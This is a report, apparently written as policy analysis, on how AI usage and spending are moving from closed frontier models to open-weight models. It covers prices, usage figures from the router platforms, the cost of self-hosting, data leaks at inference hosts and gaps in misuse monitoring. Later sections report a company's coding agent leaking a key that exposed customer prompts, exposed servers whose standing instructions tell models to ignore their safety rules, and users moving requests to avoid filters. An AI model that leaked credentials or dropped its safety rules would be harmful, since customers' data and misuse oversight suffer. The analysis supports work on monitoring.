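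Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate suggests that such cuts are part of a longer trend. Roodman and Bye calculated the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a difficult science exam for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

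The price of a given level of capability falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new and 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge extra for a new capability only until competitors catch up. At the initial rate, a level of capability costs about a quarter of its original price after four months, which is when an open-weight model typically reaches it. Open-weight models may cause part of that fall, because the estimate uses the price of the cheapest model, whoever makes it.

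The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat to frontier companies than they look, because frontier developers' models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. Patience, an industry analyst, thinks open-weight models can set the price without winning much of the market. If both are right, open-weight models make AI cheaper for everyone while much of the use stays on closed services.

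In one small example, Simon Willison moved a demonstration website from one of Google's cheapest models to Luna after the July price cut, because Luna had become cheaper (Willison, 2026). A cost-conscious developer with an easy task might have chosen an open-weight model, but Willison chose another closed one, so the website's requests still went to a company that can check for misuse.

Frontier companies may not be able to keep cutting prices like this. Phillips argues that the industry's costs exceed what customers pay, and that the gap is growing. Anthropic told prospective investors that it had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, but the September cut took effect only in the last days of that quarter. If investors lose patience and prices rise again, customers with simple needs will be able to move to open-weight models.

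Price cuts will not win over customers who need privacy, such as the therapist in the Reddit forum. Someone who already owns a powerful computer pays only for electricity to run a model on it, and Siegler remarks that it is "impossible to argue with free". But at a tenth of a cent per summary, the building firm would have to summarise two million contracts to recover the price of a $2,000 computer, even if electricity were free.

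## What usage data show about the shift

A customer with simple needs can now save money with either an open-weight model or a frontier company's cheapest one, so prices alone don't show which such customers will choose. The best public evidence comes from two router platforms, OpenRouter and the AI Gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. A router platform is a marketplace that sends each request to the model the customer has chosen from hundreds made by many companies. Customers can leave closed models more easily on these platforms than almost anywhere else. On Vercel's, for example, changing models takes one line of code.

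### Passing up cheaper models in 2025

In 2025, users mostly stayed with closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combined OpenRouter's usage and price records with benchmark scores. Closed models scored about 10% higher, and open-weight models usually caught up within three to six months. Although closed models cost six times as much per token on average, they accounted for about 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue.

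Some of those closed models scored lower on benchmarks and cost more than an open-weight alternative. Nagle and Yue call such models dominated, and they calculated how much users would have saved by switching to the better, cheaper model. OpenRouter's customers would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of the platform's total revenue. Extending the calculation to the whole market, which the investment firm Menlo Ventures put at $35.1 billion, gives a saving of about $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market's size give savings of up to $48.3 billion.

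These sums depend on benchmarks measuring what customers wanted, and Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they could observe only scores and prices. The building firm had $10 at stake on each contract, so in early 2025 it should have paid the extra three cents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet if that model succeeded 0.3 percentage points more often than DeepSeek v3. Few benchmarks could detect so small a difference. The larger figure also depends on the rest of the market passing up cheaper models as often as OpenRouter's customers did.

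Nagle and Yue suggest that users may stay with a dominated model because switching is costly, they trust a brand, they don't know about the alternatives or they are reluctant to use foreign models. Their data can't separate these reasons.

A larger study, by OpenRouter itself and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had grown to about a third by late 2025. Chinese models drove much of the growth, rising from as little as 1.2% of the tokens in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks a year later. Aubakirova and colleagues thought the open-weight share had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%.

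More than half of open-weight tokens went to roleplay, a category that includes interactive fiction, games and adult content. Programming came second, with 15% to 20%. Closed models' share of all roleplay on the platform fell from about 70% in May 2025 to about 42% by the end of October. Aubakirova and colleagues think open-weight models appeal to these users partly because content filters restrict them less. If so, some of the early movement happened because closed models refused users' requests, and had little to do with price or overshoot.

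OpenRouter sorted only about 0.25% of requests into categories, all from users who had agreed to share their data in return for a discount. People with something to hide would be unlikely to agree, so the categories probably underrepresent their use.

Among open-weight models on OpenRouter, those with fewer than 15 billion weights, which a laptop can run, lost share to larger ones. But small models are also the ones people most often run themselves, and OpenRouter's data don't include that use. Aubakirova and colleagues therefore accept that total use of small models may have grown while their share on the platform fell.

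### The jump in 2026

The supposed equilibrium ended after a few months, when open-weight models passed half of OpenRouter's tokens around June 2026. In a snapshot from that month, published by Tunguz, they had 69.1% of the tokens from models that could be classified as open or closed. By November their share was 71.7%, up from 26.8% a year earlier, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces to make open-weight models easy to* (2026). That article is an AI-written summary of an announcement by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

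Most of this involves Chinese models. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-weight models alone grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March to more than half by the summer. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* reports that six of the platform's nine most used models in the week ending 22 November came from China, up from one a year before.

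Vercel's customers started moving to open-weight models later but moved just as far. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows these models rising from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June, while taking less than 4% of spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts them at 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending in July. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that they first overtook closed models in August, with 56% of tokens and 14% of spending. Their share of tokens had passed 70% in the index published in October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

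| Period | Platform | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenRouter | about 20% | under 5% | Nagle and Yue |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| June 2026 | OpenRouter | 69% | not given | Tunguz |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% | Kitson |
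| October 2026 index | Vercel | over 70% | not given | heise online |
| November 2026 | OpenRouter | 72% | not given | SnipVote |

Vercel's August figures imply that a closed token cost about eight times as much as an open-weight one. People often cite a more striking pair of Vercel numbers, in which open-weight models account for 62% of tokens but under 9% of spending, but the two numbers cover different periods. The 62% was a single-day record set on 22 August (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, 2026), and the spending figure is for July.

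The share on OpenRouter hardly rose between June and November, so the shift there may have levelled off at around 70%. But the two figures come from different sources, which may not have classified the same models.

DeepSeek accounts for much of the total. In the week ending 22 November, two versions of its V4.1 Flash model processed about 80 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens. Without them, open-weight models would still have had a slim majority, at about 54%.

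Use of closed models has grown even as their share has fallen. OpenRouter's weekly volume was 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025, according to Yicai Global, and 29 times that a year later. If the closed share fell from 73% to 28% over the same period, closed models went from about 5 trillion tokens a week to about 59 trillion, an elevenfold increase. On Vercel, total volume grew by 59% in July, so closed models processed about 43% more tokens than in June even though their share dropped by seven points. So far, most of the shift to open-weight models on these platforms has come from people choosing them for new work.

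That also limits what we can learn from the jump about why customers passed up cheaper models in 2025. The quick reversal in shares makes lasting brand loyalty or a general distrust of Chinese models seem less likely as the main explanation. But the platform grew 29-fold in a year, so most of its tokens may come from new customers, and those who passed up cheaper models in 2025 may still be doing so.

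### Which work moved

Google lost the most volume on Vercel. Its share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to about a quarter. The change was concentrated in consumer products, especially personal assistants, where Google's share fell by more than half in one month and DeepSeek's more than tripled. Anthropic's share of all tokens barely changed, from 32% in June to 30% in July.

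This looks like the low-end disruption Christensen described. Google had been supplying cheap, high-volume work, and DeepSeek supplied it more cheaply. In Vercel's view, buyers first decide what level of model a task requires and then choose on price among the models at that level, so DeepSeek and Claude Opus "were never competing". But requests that move from Google to DeepSeek matter as much for monitoring as requests that move from Opus would, because Google is also a frontier company that can check what its customers send.

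The expensive work moved much less. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's platform, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the coding spending. In June, Anthropic also received at least 72% of the spending in each of the three uses where Vercel considers mistakes most serious: coding agents, agents for back-office work and tools that generate whole apps. This is roughly what the switching rule predicts.

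Open-weight models now appear to be entering that market too. Their share of spending more than doubled in July, and more than 90% of the increase came from Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.2, both designed for long tasks by agents, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, so their buyers presumably want more than a low price. By the end of July, the average request to Kimi K3 was as long as the average request to Claude Opus 4.8.

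Some customers saved money by switching to cheaper models from the same supplier. Between July and August, Fable 5's share of all spending on Vercel's platform fell from 13.2% to 4.9%. Nine in ten of the teams using this Anthropic model cut back, and more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model. Anthropic's share of total spending fell only one percentage point, to 64%. Similarly, 85% of the volume OpenAI added in July went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family.

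Data for the month after Vercel's August index, as Kitson describes them, suggest that many teams cut their costs on Anthropic without leaving it. Vercel had written in the August index that cutting costs on Anthropic "means leaving Anthropic".

### Whether customers stay with a model

If customers rarely switch models, those who chose a closed model because it was the first to do a job well could stay with it long after an open-weight model had caught up. Aubakirova and colleagues found that certain groups of early users kept using a model far longer than people who arrived later. They call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect, in which users who find a model that fits their problem have little reason to keep looking. Such loyalty would most benefit frontier companies, which usually reach new capabilities first.

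But those loyal users seem to be a minority. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's platform ran on models added in the previous six months. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. By November, Vercel put a model's half-life at six weeks, and most traffic ran on models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*).

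Many of these changes are upgrades to a newer model from the same supplier, such as a move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic has received at least 61% of the spending on Vercel's platform every month since December 2025, even though almost all the models there changed during that time.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later a US export-control order forced the company to suspend it until 1 July. When it came back, daily use returned almost exactly to its previous level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. This is weak evidence about loyalty, because few teams had had time to try the model in June. It suggests, though, that demand for the strongest model didn't depend on a fixed group of enthusiasts.

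Because customers switch models so quickly, open-weight models could lose a share built up over six months in another six. A customer who moved to DeepSeek in June to save money can leave in December for the same reason, perhaps for a frontier company's newly cheap model. In the week to 22 November, the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 6.7% fewer tokens than the week before, while the leading American ones processed almost 30% more, though one week is little evidence of a trend.

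### Inside large companies

Router platforms attract developers who like to compare models. Large companies buy more slowly and often sign contracts with one supplier, but some already use open-weight models for much of their AI work. AT&T, the American telecoms company, uses them for about 40% of its AI work and aims to reach 70%.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees described the shift to Chinese open-weight models as widespread. According to The Record's summary, their report said that startups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, and it named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and want to keep such models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to choose prominent examples. The list shows that large firms can make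 the change, but it doesn't measure how many have.

IT Brew found that such use is still far from the norm in large firms. Vercel's figures from June show that about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production, even though customers could switch by changing one line of code. Open-weight models already had 29% of all tokens on the platform at the time, so a fairly small group of customers must have been using them very heavily. Adoption has probably risen since, because the token share has more than doubled.

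Ramp's data on business spending cover a broader group of American companies than data from a router platform. Fortune (2026) reports that frontier models' share of AI use among Ramp's customers fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The average price these customers paid per million tokens had dropped from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. The top 1% of spenders, who supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, spent nearly 10% less per employee in August.

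These figures are evidence that ordinary businesses, too, are moving away from the strongest models. But work that leaves a frontier model may stay with OpenAI by going to a small closed model such as Luna, so the figures don't show that 55% of business use has moved to open-weight models.

### What the router platforms miss

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter accounted for just under 1% of the market in 2025. Even if 70% of its tokens went to open-weight models, those tokens would amount to less than 0.7% of all use.

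OpenRouter has since grown much faster than the market. It processes 210 trillion tokens a week, or about 350 million a second. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply a world total of nearly 5 billion a second, which would put OpenRouter's share at about 7%. The true share is probably lower because the world total has kept growing since Epoch AI published its figures, but even 7% is a small and unusual sample.

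According to Yicai Global, the platform's figures exclude developers' own services, the big cloud companies, models that firms run on their own premises, and consumer apps. The missing usage includes both closed and open-weight models.

OpenRouter's data omit a very large amount of closed-model use. Most people use AI through apps such as ChatGPT, whose traffic doesn't pass through a router platform. Companies that are happy with one supplier also have little need for a router, so those that use one are the most inclined to compare suppliers. Google alone processes more than three times as many tokens as OpenRouter. If nearly all of Google's tokens run on its own closed models, adding them to OpenRouter's would lower the open-weight share from 72% to about 16%.

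The platforms can't count use of models that people run on laptops or rented machines, or requests sent straight to an inference host. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures of open-weight adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies partly on the growth of three hosts, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, because he hasn't seen the big cloud companies report open-weight use separately. Among the uses the platforms miss, those on private machines matter most for monitoring and are the hardest to estimate.

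Even within the platforms, the counts have biases:

- **Free models.** Developers sometimes give a model away to attract users. Dataconomy notes that giveaways raised the token count of MiniMax M2.5, and Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of one comparison of coding use because its models had been free for a time. In early December 2026 a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the ten most used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with 4.6 trillion tokens a week.
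- **New releases.** Customers test a new model heavily and may then drop it. Tencent's Hy4 flash, launched in November, lost 65% of its weekly volume on OpenRouter between one week and the next.
- **Definitions.** Vercel's monthly shares count only four developers that serve their own open-weight models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI. They leave out Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the true open-weight share on the platform is higher.
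- **List prices.** Vercel values every request at the developer's published price. A large customer with a discount pays less than the figures imply, and so does anyone using a promotion.
- **Revisions.** Vercel first gave the open-weight share for April as 11% and later as 13%.

None of these is large enough to explain the rise in open-weight models' share of Vercel's tokens from about an eighth to more than two-thirds. The rise on the platforms is real, but uncertainty about the rest of the market is far greater than any error in the platforms' counts. The platforms leave out very large closed services, so the open-weight share of all AI use is probably well below half.

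### Tokens, spending, users and tasks

People quote the share of tokens most often because platforms publish it every week or month, but it can differ greatly from the share of spending, customers or requests. Suppose a platform has ten customers. Nine are software firms that each send 400 coding requests of 25,000 tokens to a closed model at $5 per million tokens. The tenth runs a website and sends 45,000 short comments, each 2,000 tokens including instructions, to an open-weight model at 50 cents per million. The open-weight model then has half of the tokens, 9% of the spending, 10% of the customers and 93% of the requests.

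| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Requests | 3,600 | 45,000 | 93% |
| Tokens | 90 million | 90 million | 50% |
| Spending | $450 | $45 | 9% |

Spending shows who earns money from AI and roughly where difficult work runs, because people rarely pay high prices for easy work. Token counts are useful for planning data centres, but they are a poor guide to monitoring. A dangerous question may take fifty tokens, while an agent that rereads the same program at every step can use a million on one harmless job.

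The share of requests is a closer measure of how much use escapes monitoring, because misuse monitoring checks individual exchanges. In the example, a frontier company would see only 7% of the exchanges on the platform. But if the other 93% are comments about holiday photographs, very little misuse has escaped monitoring.

Customer numbers show how many people already have an alternative to closed models. Someone who uses both a closed model and an alternative can send each request to the one where it is less likely to attract attention, so a small share of customers could include a large share of those who mean harm. The 2025 roleplay figures suggest that users do choose models this way, since those who ran into filters appear to have been among the first to leave. Most of them wanted fiction, but a fraudster whose requests are refused by a closed model has the same reason to leave.

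The most useful figure would be the share of requests on sensitive subjects, such as breaking into computers or handling dangerous viruses, that go to unmonitored models. Data from Vercel and OpenRouter don't provide it, because they sort requests into broad uses such as coding, education and roleplay, and don't show whether anyone monitors the requests sent to open-weight models. Until someone measures that share, spending is probably the best proxy for misuse that needs a very capable model, such as a long attack on a well-defended company. In August, 86% of spending on Vercel's platform still went to closed models. For misuse that a cheap model can manage, such as writing scam messages, the share of requests is a better proxy, and it has probably shifted much further toward open-weight models.

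## Where open-weight models run and who can see the use

Whether anyone can check a request to an open-weight model depends on whose machine runs it, and most such requests seem to go to a company's servers. The inference host Fireworks (2026) announced in July that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day, up from 15 trillion about a year earlier. Constellation Research reports that Together AI handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, or about 13 trillion a day. By Epoch AI's figures, the world total is nearly 5 billion tokens a second, or more than 400 trillion a day, so these two hosts alone may account for about an eighth of all AI use.

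Hosts publish such numbers to impress customers and investors, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. Together AI says its traffic grew to 400 trillion tokens a month from about 30 billion nine months earlier. But *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* (Tunguz, 2025) cites a company figure of 2 trillion a day in September 2025, or about 60 trillion a month. The 30 billion figure may have covered only one of the company's products.

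Fireworks' figures are also hard to reconcile. Lambert reports that in early November the company claimed more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customised models alone, and said this business had more than doubled since the summer. Yet in July it had said that customised models already accounted for 95% of its 40 trillion daily tokens. Its total could now be anywhere from about 40 trillion a day to the 100 trillion or more that Lambert expects.

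Fireworks' customers, which include Uber and Shopify, mostly pay Fireworks to run the models they have altered. Constellation Research predicts that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they start hosting models themselves, because a hosting company maintains the chips for them.

### What the machine has to hold

Few users could run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the hosting company Featherless AI, even though each weight is stored in little more than half a byte.

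Yotta Labs (2026) calculates that running Kimi K3 on eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each would leave no room for the text of a request, and puts the minimum at roughly 2 terabytes. AMD fits the model on one server with eight of its own chips, which each have about 50% more memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving customers.

Other large models fit on equipment that a wealthy enthusiast could buy. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. The model has 816 billion weights, which would fill 408 gigabytes at half a byte each. Osman (2026), the founder of a company that helps people run models locally, gives further examples in the talk *The Desktop Frontier*.

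| Model | Weights | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | A personal computer |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | One gaming graphics card |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | A workstation under a desk, or a server with eight professional graphics cards |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Two Mac Studios |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | A server with eight of AMD's data-centre chips |

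Osman predicts that by late 2027 a single gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2. Osman bases this on a study of 51 open models, in which the number of weights needed for a given benchmark score halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, GLM 5.2's 744 billion weights would shrink to about 47 billion in 14 months, which would fit on the card. The forecast is reasonable if the trend continues, but the trend comes from five benchmarks and may not hold for the long tasks that agents do.

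### What it costs to own the machine

Suppose a $4,000 computer lasts three years, generates 50 tokens a second and draws 200 watts while working, and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If it ran nonstop, it would generate about 4.7 billion tokens, so the purchase price would come to 85 cents per million tokens. Generating a million tokens takes 5.6 hours and 1.1 kilowatt-hours, which adds 17 cents and brings the total to about $1.00.

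Hardly anyone keeps a computer writing day and night. If it works only a fraction u of the time, the purchase price is spread over fewer tokens:

cost per million tokens = $0.85 / u + $0.17

| Share of the time in use | Time per day | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 minutes | $85 |
| 10% | 2.4 hours | $8.60 |
| 50% | 12 hours | $1.90 |
| 100% | 24 hours | $1.00 |

In late November, Together AI charged $1.50 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026). The home computer would have to generate text for about 15 hours a day to match that price, and might have to run a weaker model.

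Vantage also gives a much lower average price for the same model, about 8 cents per million tokens. That average includes the tokens the model reads, which make up almost 98% of the total and cost far less than the tokens it writes, so it isn't comparable to the $8.60, which covers only written tokens.

The building firm's contract summaries allow a fairer comparison. At Together AI's list prices, reading 8,000 tokens and writing 400 for each contract would cost 0.36 cents. The home computer would take about 16 seconds per contract if it reads 1,000 tokens a second. Each summary would then cost 0.69 cents if the computer is in use 10% of the time, or 0.08 cents if it is in constant use. But a firm that signs ten contracts a week would use the computer for less than three minutes a week, so each summary would cost more than $2.50 over three years.

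The result depends on the machine's resale value. If its owner can sell it for half the purchase price after three years, the cost at 10% use falls to $4.40 per million tokens. Osman says one popular gaming card from 2020 now sells for more than it cost new. For someone who already owns the computer, the only cost is the 17 cents for electricity, compared with Together AI's $1.50.

A host can charge so little because many customers share each machine. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch every weight used for that token from memory. For a model that uses 27 billion weights per token at half a byte each, that is 13.5 gigabytes per token, or 675 gigabytes a second at 50 tokens a second. Fetching the weights usually takes longer than calculating with them, so a chip serving one person spends most of its time waiting for memory.

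If 64 customers are waiting for their next token, the host can fetch the weights once and use them to calculate all 64 tokens. The cost per token falls as more customers join, until the calculations take longer than fetching the weights or the customers' text fills the memory. The thirtyfold energy advantage that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured for a data-centre chip came partly from this sharing.

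A host's customers also work at different hours, so its machines spend less time idle. And the host can reuse earlier computation when requests begin with the same text, which happens when an agent rereads a program at every step. Vantage estimates that 84.5% of the input to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Together AI was repeated text like this, which cut the average price of input from 37.5 cents to about 5 cents per million tokens.

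Someone who runs many agents at home can also share the fetching among them. Osman says that eight gaming cards, which once held a single 70-billion-weight model, can now run about 15 agents at once. Self-hosting is therefore most likely to save money for people who keep many agents busy all day.

### Who can read a hosted request

A customer who sends a request to a router platform or a host may not know which company will run it. OpenRouter passes requests to hosts, and some hosts pass them on again. Each company along the way can read the request and the answer.

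The security company Dragos tested what happens to such requests (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Its researchers sent about two million prompts to popular AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for Amazon's cloud. If a person or program opened the address or tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt it had come from.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three hosts had leaked customers' data to intruders and did not know until the researchers told them. At one host, intruders took every prompt the researchers sent during a few short periods, and tried some of the keys in those prompts within hours. At the other two, intruders took some prompts that the researchers had marked for zero retention, which means the host should not store them. The researchers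 also found a marketplace that gives each request to the cheapest reseller, who can switch on logging and keep the text. Some of the resellers appeared to be individuals using home internet connections.

Together AI disclosed one of the leaks in *Security event* (2026). It had collected samples of customers' prompts to three models on a few days in June and July and stored them for software testing. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI agents then published a key to the private store, and an intruder downloaded the samples. An Optimizely directory lists Together AI as neither logging nor retaining prompts, so customers can't rely on such listings.

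In November, Fireworks told customers about its second hack in weeks (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The intruders obtained customer data and some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app (Ofonagoro, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, 2026).

Dragos also found that the systems of MiniMax, a Chinese developer, opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from requests forwarded by other companies and automatically opened some of them. It says it has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed, and that it found no sign that prompts had reached outsiders. Customers who chose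 another company to run a MiniMax model may therefore still have been sending their text to MiniMax.

OpenRouter removed three hosts and stopped treating 125 of the services on its platform as safe for zero-retention requests, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It is also testing network routes to find out which hosts forward requests elsewhere, so it evidently can't yet be sure where every request runs.

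These incidents show that companies can usually read hosted requests, but reading them to test software, or leaking them to thieves, doesn't stop misuse. Some hosts try to make requests unreadable even to themselves. NEAR AI has a confidential mode that uses special hardware to shield requests while the model processes them. The company admits in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder on 8 November could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. If such shielding worked perfectly, the host couldn't check requests for misuse unless it built the check into the shielded part of the system.

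### Why some people self-host anyway

These leaks give customers with secrets a better reason to pay extra for self-hosting. Even so, the Dragos researchers think that for most teams it makes sense only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine they list costs $6,950. At the speed and power use assumed above, it would cost about $14.90 per million tokens at 10% utilization.

Data rules can determine where a model runs, regardless of cost. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* describes Taiwanese government guidelines that bar staff from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI. The guidelines make an exception for models running on the government's own premises, depending on how secret the material is and once someone has confirmed that the setup is secure. Hong Kong tells its officials not to enter classified or personal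 data into outside AI services. A private company with less strict rules may need only a host in the right country, or a contract that limits what data the host may keep.

Control is another motive. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June, but nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. Osman expects closed services to raise prices and tighten usage limits, and argues that owners also protect themselves against both. A customer can get much of this protection without buying hardware, by keeping a copy of the weights and paying whichever host is cheapest. The customer would need its own machine only if every host stopped offering the model.

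Many companies choose open-weight models for benefits they can get from a hosting provider, without running the models themselves. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites lower cost, more choice and the freedom to fit a model to a particular job.

Working without a connection, for instance on a ship or at a remote building site, requires local inference. Speed is a weaker reason to run a model locally. A local model doesn't wait for a network, which helps with very short answers such as completing a word. For longer answers, a data centre is usually faster because its chips fetch the weights from memory much more quickly.

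Some people leave frontier APIs because of refusals and account limits, and not all of them want to do harm. A security tester looks for weaknesses in a client's computers with the client's permission, but the tester's requests can look like an attacker's. Suppose a safety filter wrongly blocks one in 500 ordinary requests and one in 20 security requests. On average, an office worker who sends 20 ordinary requests a day would be wrongly blocked once every five working weeks, while a tester who sends 20 security requests a day would be wrongly blocked once a day.

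Some hosts compete for security testers. NEAR AI advertises "private, uncensored models" for finding security flaws. Frontier companies try to keep these customers by vetting them first, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program. But Google Cloud does not support the programme, so a tester whose employer buys Claude there would have to use another service to take part.

Nobody seems to have measured how many lawful users have left frontier services because of refusals. The best evidence is the roleplay traffic on OpenRouter in 2025, which suggests that filters can drive away a large group of users by blocking what they want. Most office workers rarely get a refusal, so the frontier companies probably lose few customers overall to stricter safeguards. Those who leave would mainly work in fields such as security and biology, where lawful and harmful requests look alike. A malicious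 user of an uncensored model would then be harder to pick out, because many lawful users would be asking it similar questions.

### Counting machines outside the hosts

No company sees all self-hosted use, but researchers can find some of the machines running the models. *Silent Brothers* describes a survey by SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. They looked for computers running Ollama, a popular free program for local inference. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting.

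Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. China had about 30% of them and the United States just over 20%, according to TechInformed. More than a third appeared in only one scan. About 23,000 machines, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all sightings.

SentinelLABS grouped the machines by type of network and found 32% on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telephone and home internet networks. A cloud company can shut down a machine it rents out if it learns of the problem. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method.

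The models were mostly small, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights. The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all now old. Nearly half of the machines offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other programs. At least 201 machines, about one in 900, had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could read the instructions on only some machines. The count would also miss models that had been fine-tuned not to refuse requests.

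Exposed machines are themselves a danger because strangers can use them without an account. A spammer can generate messages on someone else's computer while the owner pays for the electricity. If the machine is on a home connection and its model can use tools, an attacker may also be able to make traffic appear to come from an ordinary household.

The survey can't show how much people use local models. It found only machines that their owners had exposed, often by mistake. Careful owners, whether therapists or criminals, would keep the default setting, so the survey would miss them. It also left out other programs for local inference, such as llama.cpp, and counted machines, not requests. It may have counted some machines twice if their internet addresses changed between scans. An earlier search by the network company Cisco found only about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, so the count depends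 heavily on how and for how long researchers look.

If all 23,000 frequently seen machines generated 50 tokens a second without stopping, they would produce about 0.1 trillion tokens a day. Fireworks reported processing 40 trillion tokens a day in July, but most of a host's tokens are input. If 2.3% are output, as Vantage estimates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Together AI, Fireworks generates about 0.9 trillion a day, roughly nine times as many as those machines could.

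Matching Fireworks' output would take about two million home computers, each generating text for 2.4 hours a day. That many people may well own a suitable computer, but few would run a model on it for that long. Hosts therefore probably account for most open-weight use, measured in tokens. Local inference could still account for a much larger share of users than of tokens, since a person who asks a few questions a day uses hardly any tokens.

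### What hosts do about misuse

If most open-weight use runs on hosts, then those companies could check most of it for misuse. Hosts have rules against misuse. Together AI's terms, for example, include an acceptable-use policy and content restrictions, according to a record kept by ConductAtlas (2026). It is much harder to find out how hosts detect customers who break such rules.

Together AI's head of security gave a talk on the company's defences. The slides, Chamorro's *Guardrails Gone Wild* (2025), list prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text take control of a model, and attacks that trick or corrupt a model. These are mainly threats to the host and its customers. A host can defend against all of them and still fail to notice a customer using the model to write scam messages. But one talk is weak evidence of what a company checks for, and the company may prefer not to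 describe its checks to the people it wants to catch.

The big cloud companies describe their checks in more detail, but mainly for closed models. Google Cloud runs classifiers on requests to Google's own models, and may store a customer's prompts for human review if the classifiers flag something suspicious. For a category of models it calls "Advanced AI", Google's staff may also question the customer and suspend the account. All the models it names in this category are from Anthropic, including every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. When customers use Claude through DigitalOcean, Anthropic may run its own classifiers on their requests.

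The developer of a closed model can demand such checks, as Anthropic did for Fable on Amazon's cloud. The developer of an open-weight model has much less influence, because it can't easily tell whether a host follows any conditions in the licence, and a host that already has the weights can keep running the model even if the developer objects.

Hosts also have commercial reasons to store less of their customers' text. After the November leaks, customers will want more assurance that hosts delete it, and OpenRouter now demands proof before it restores a host's zero-retention status. A host that stores nothing can still screen each request as it passes, but it can't easily spot attacks that show up only across many requests.

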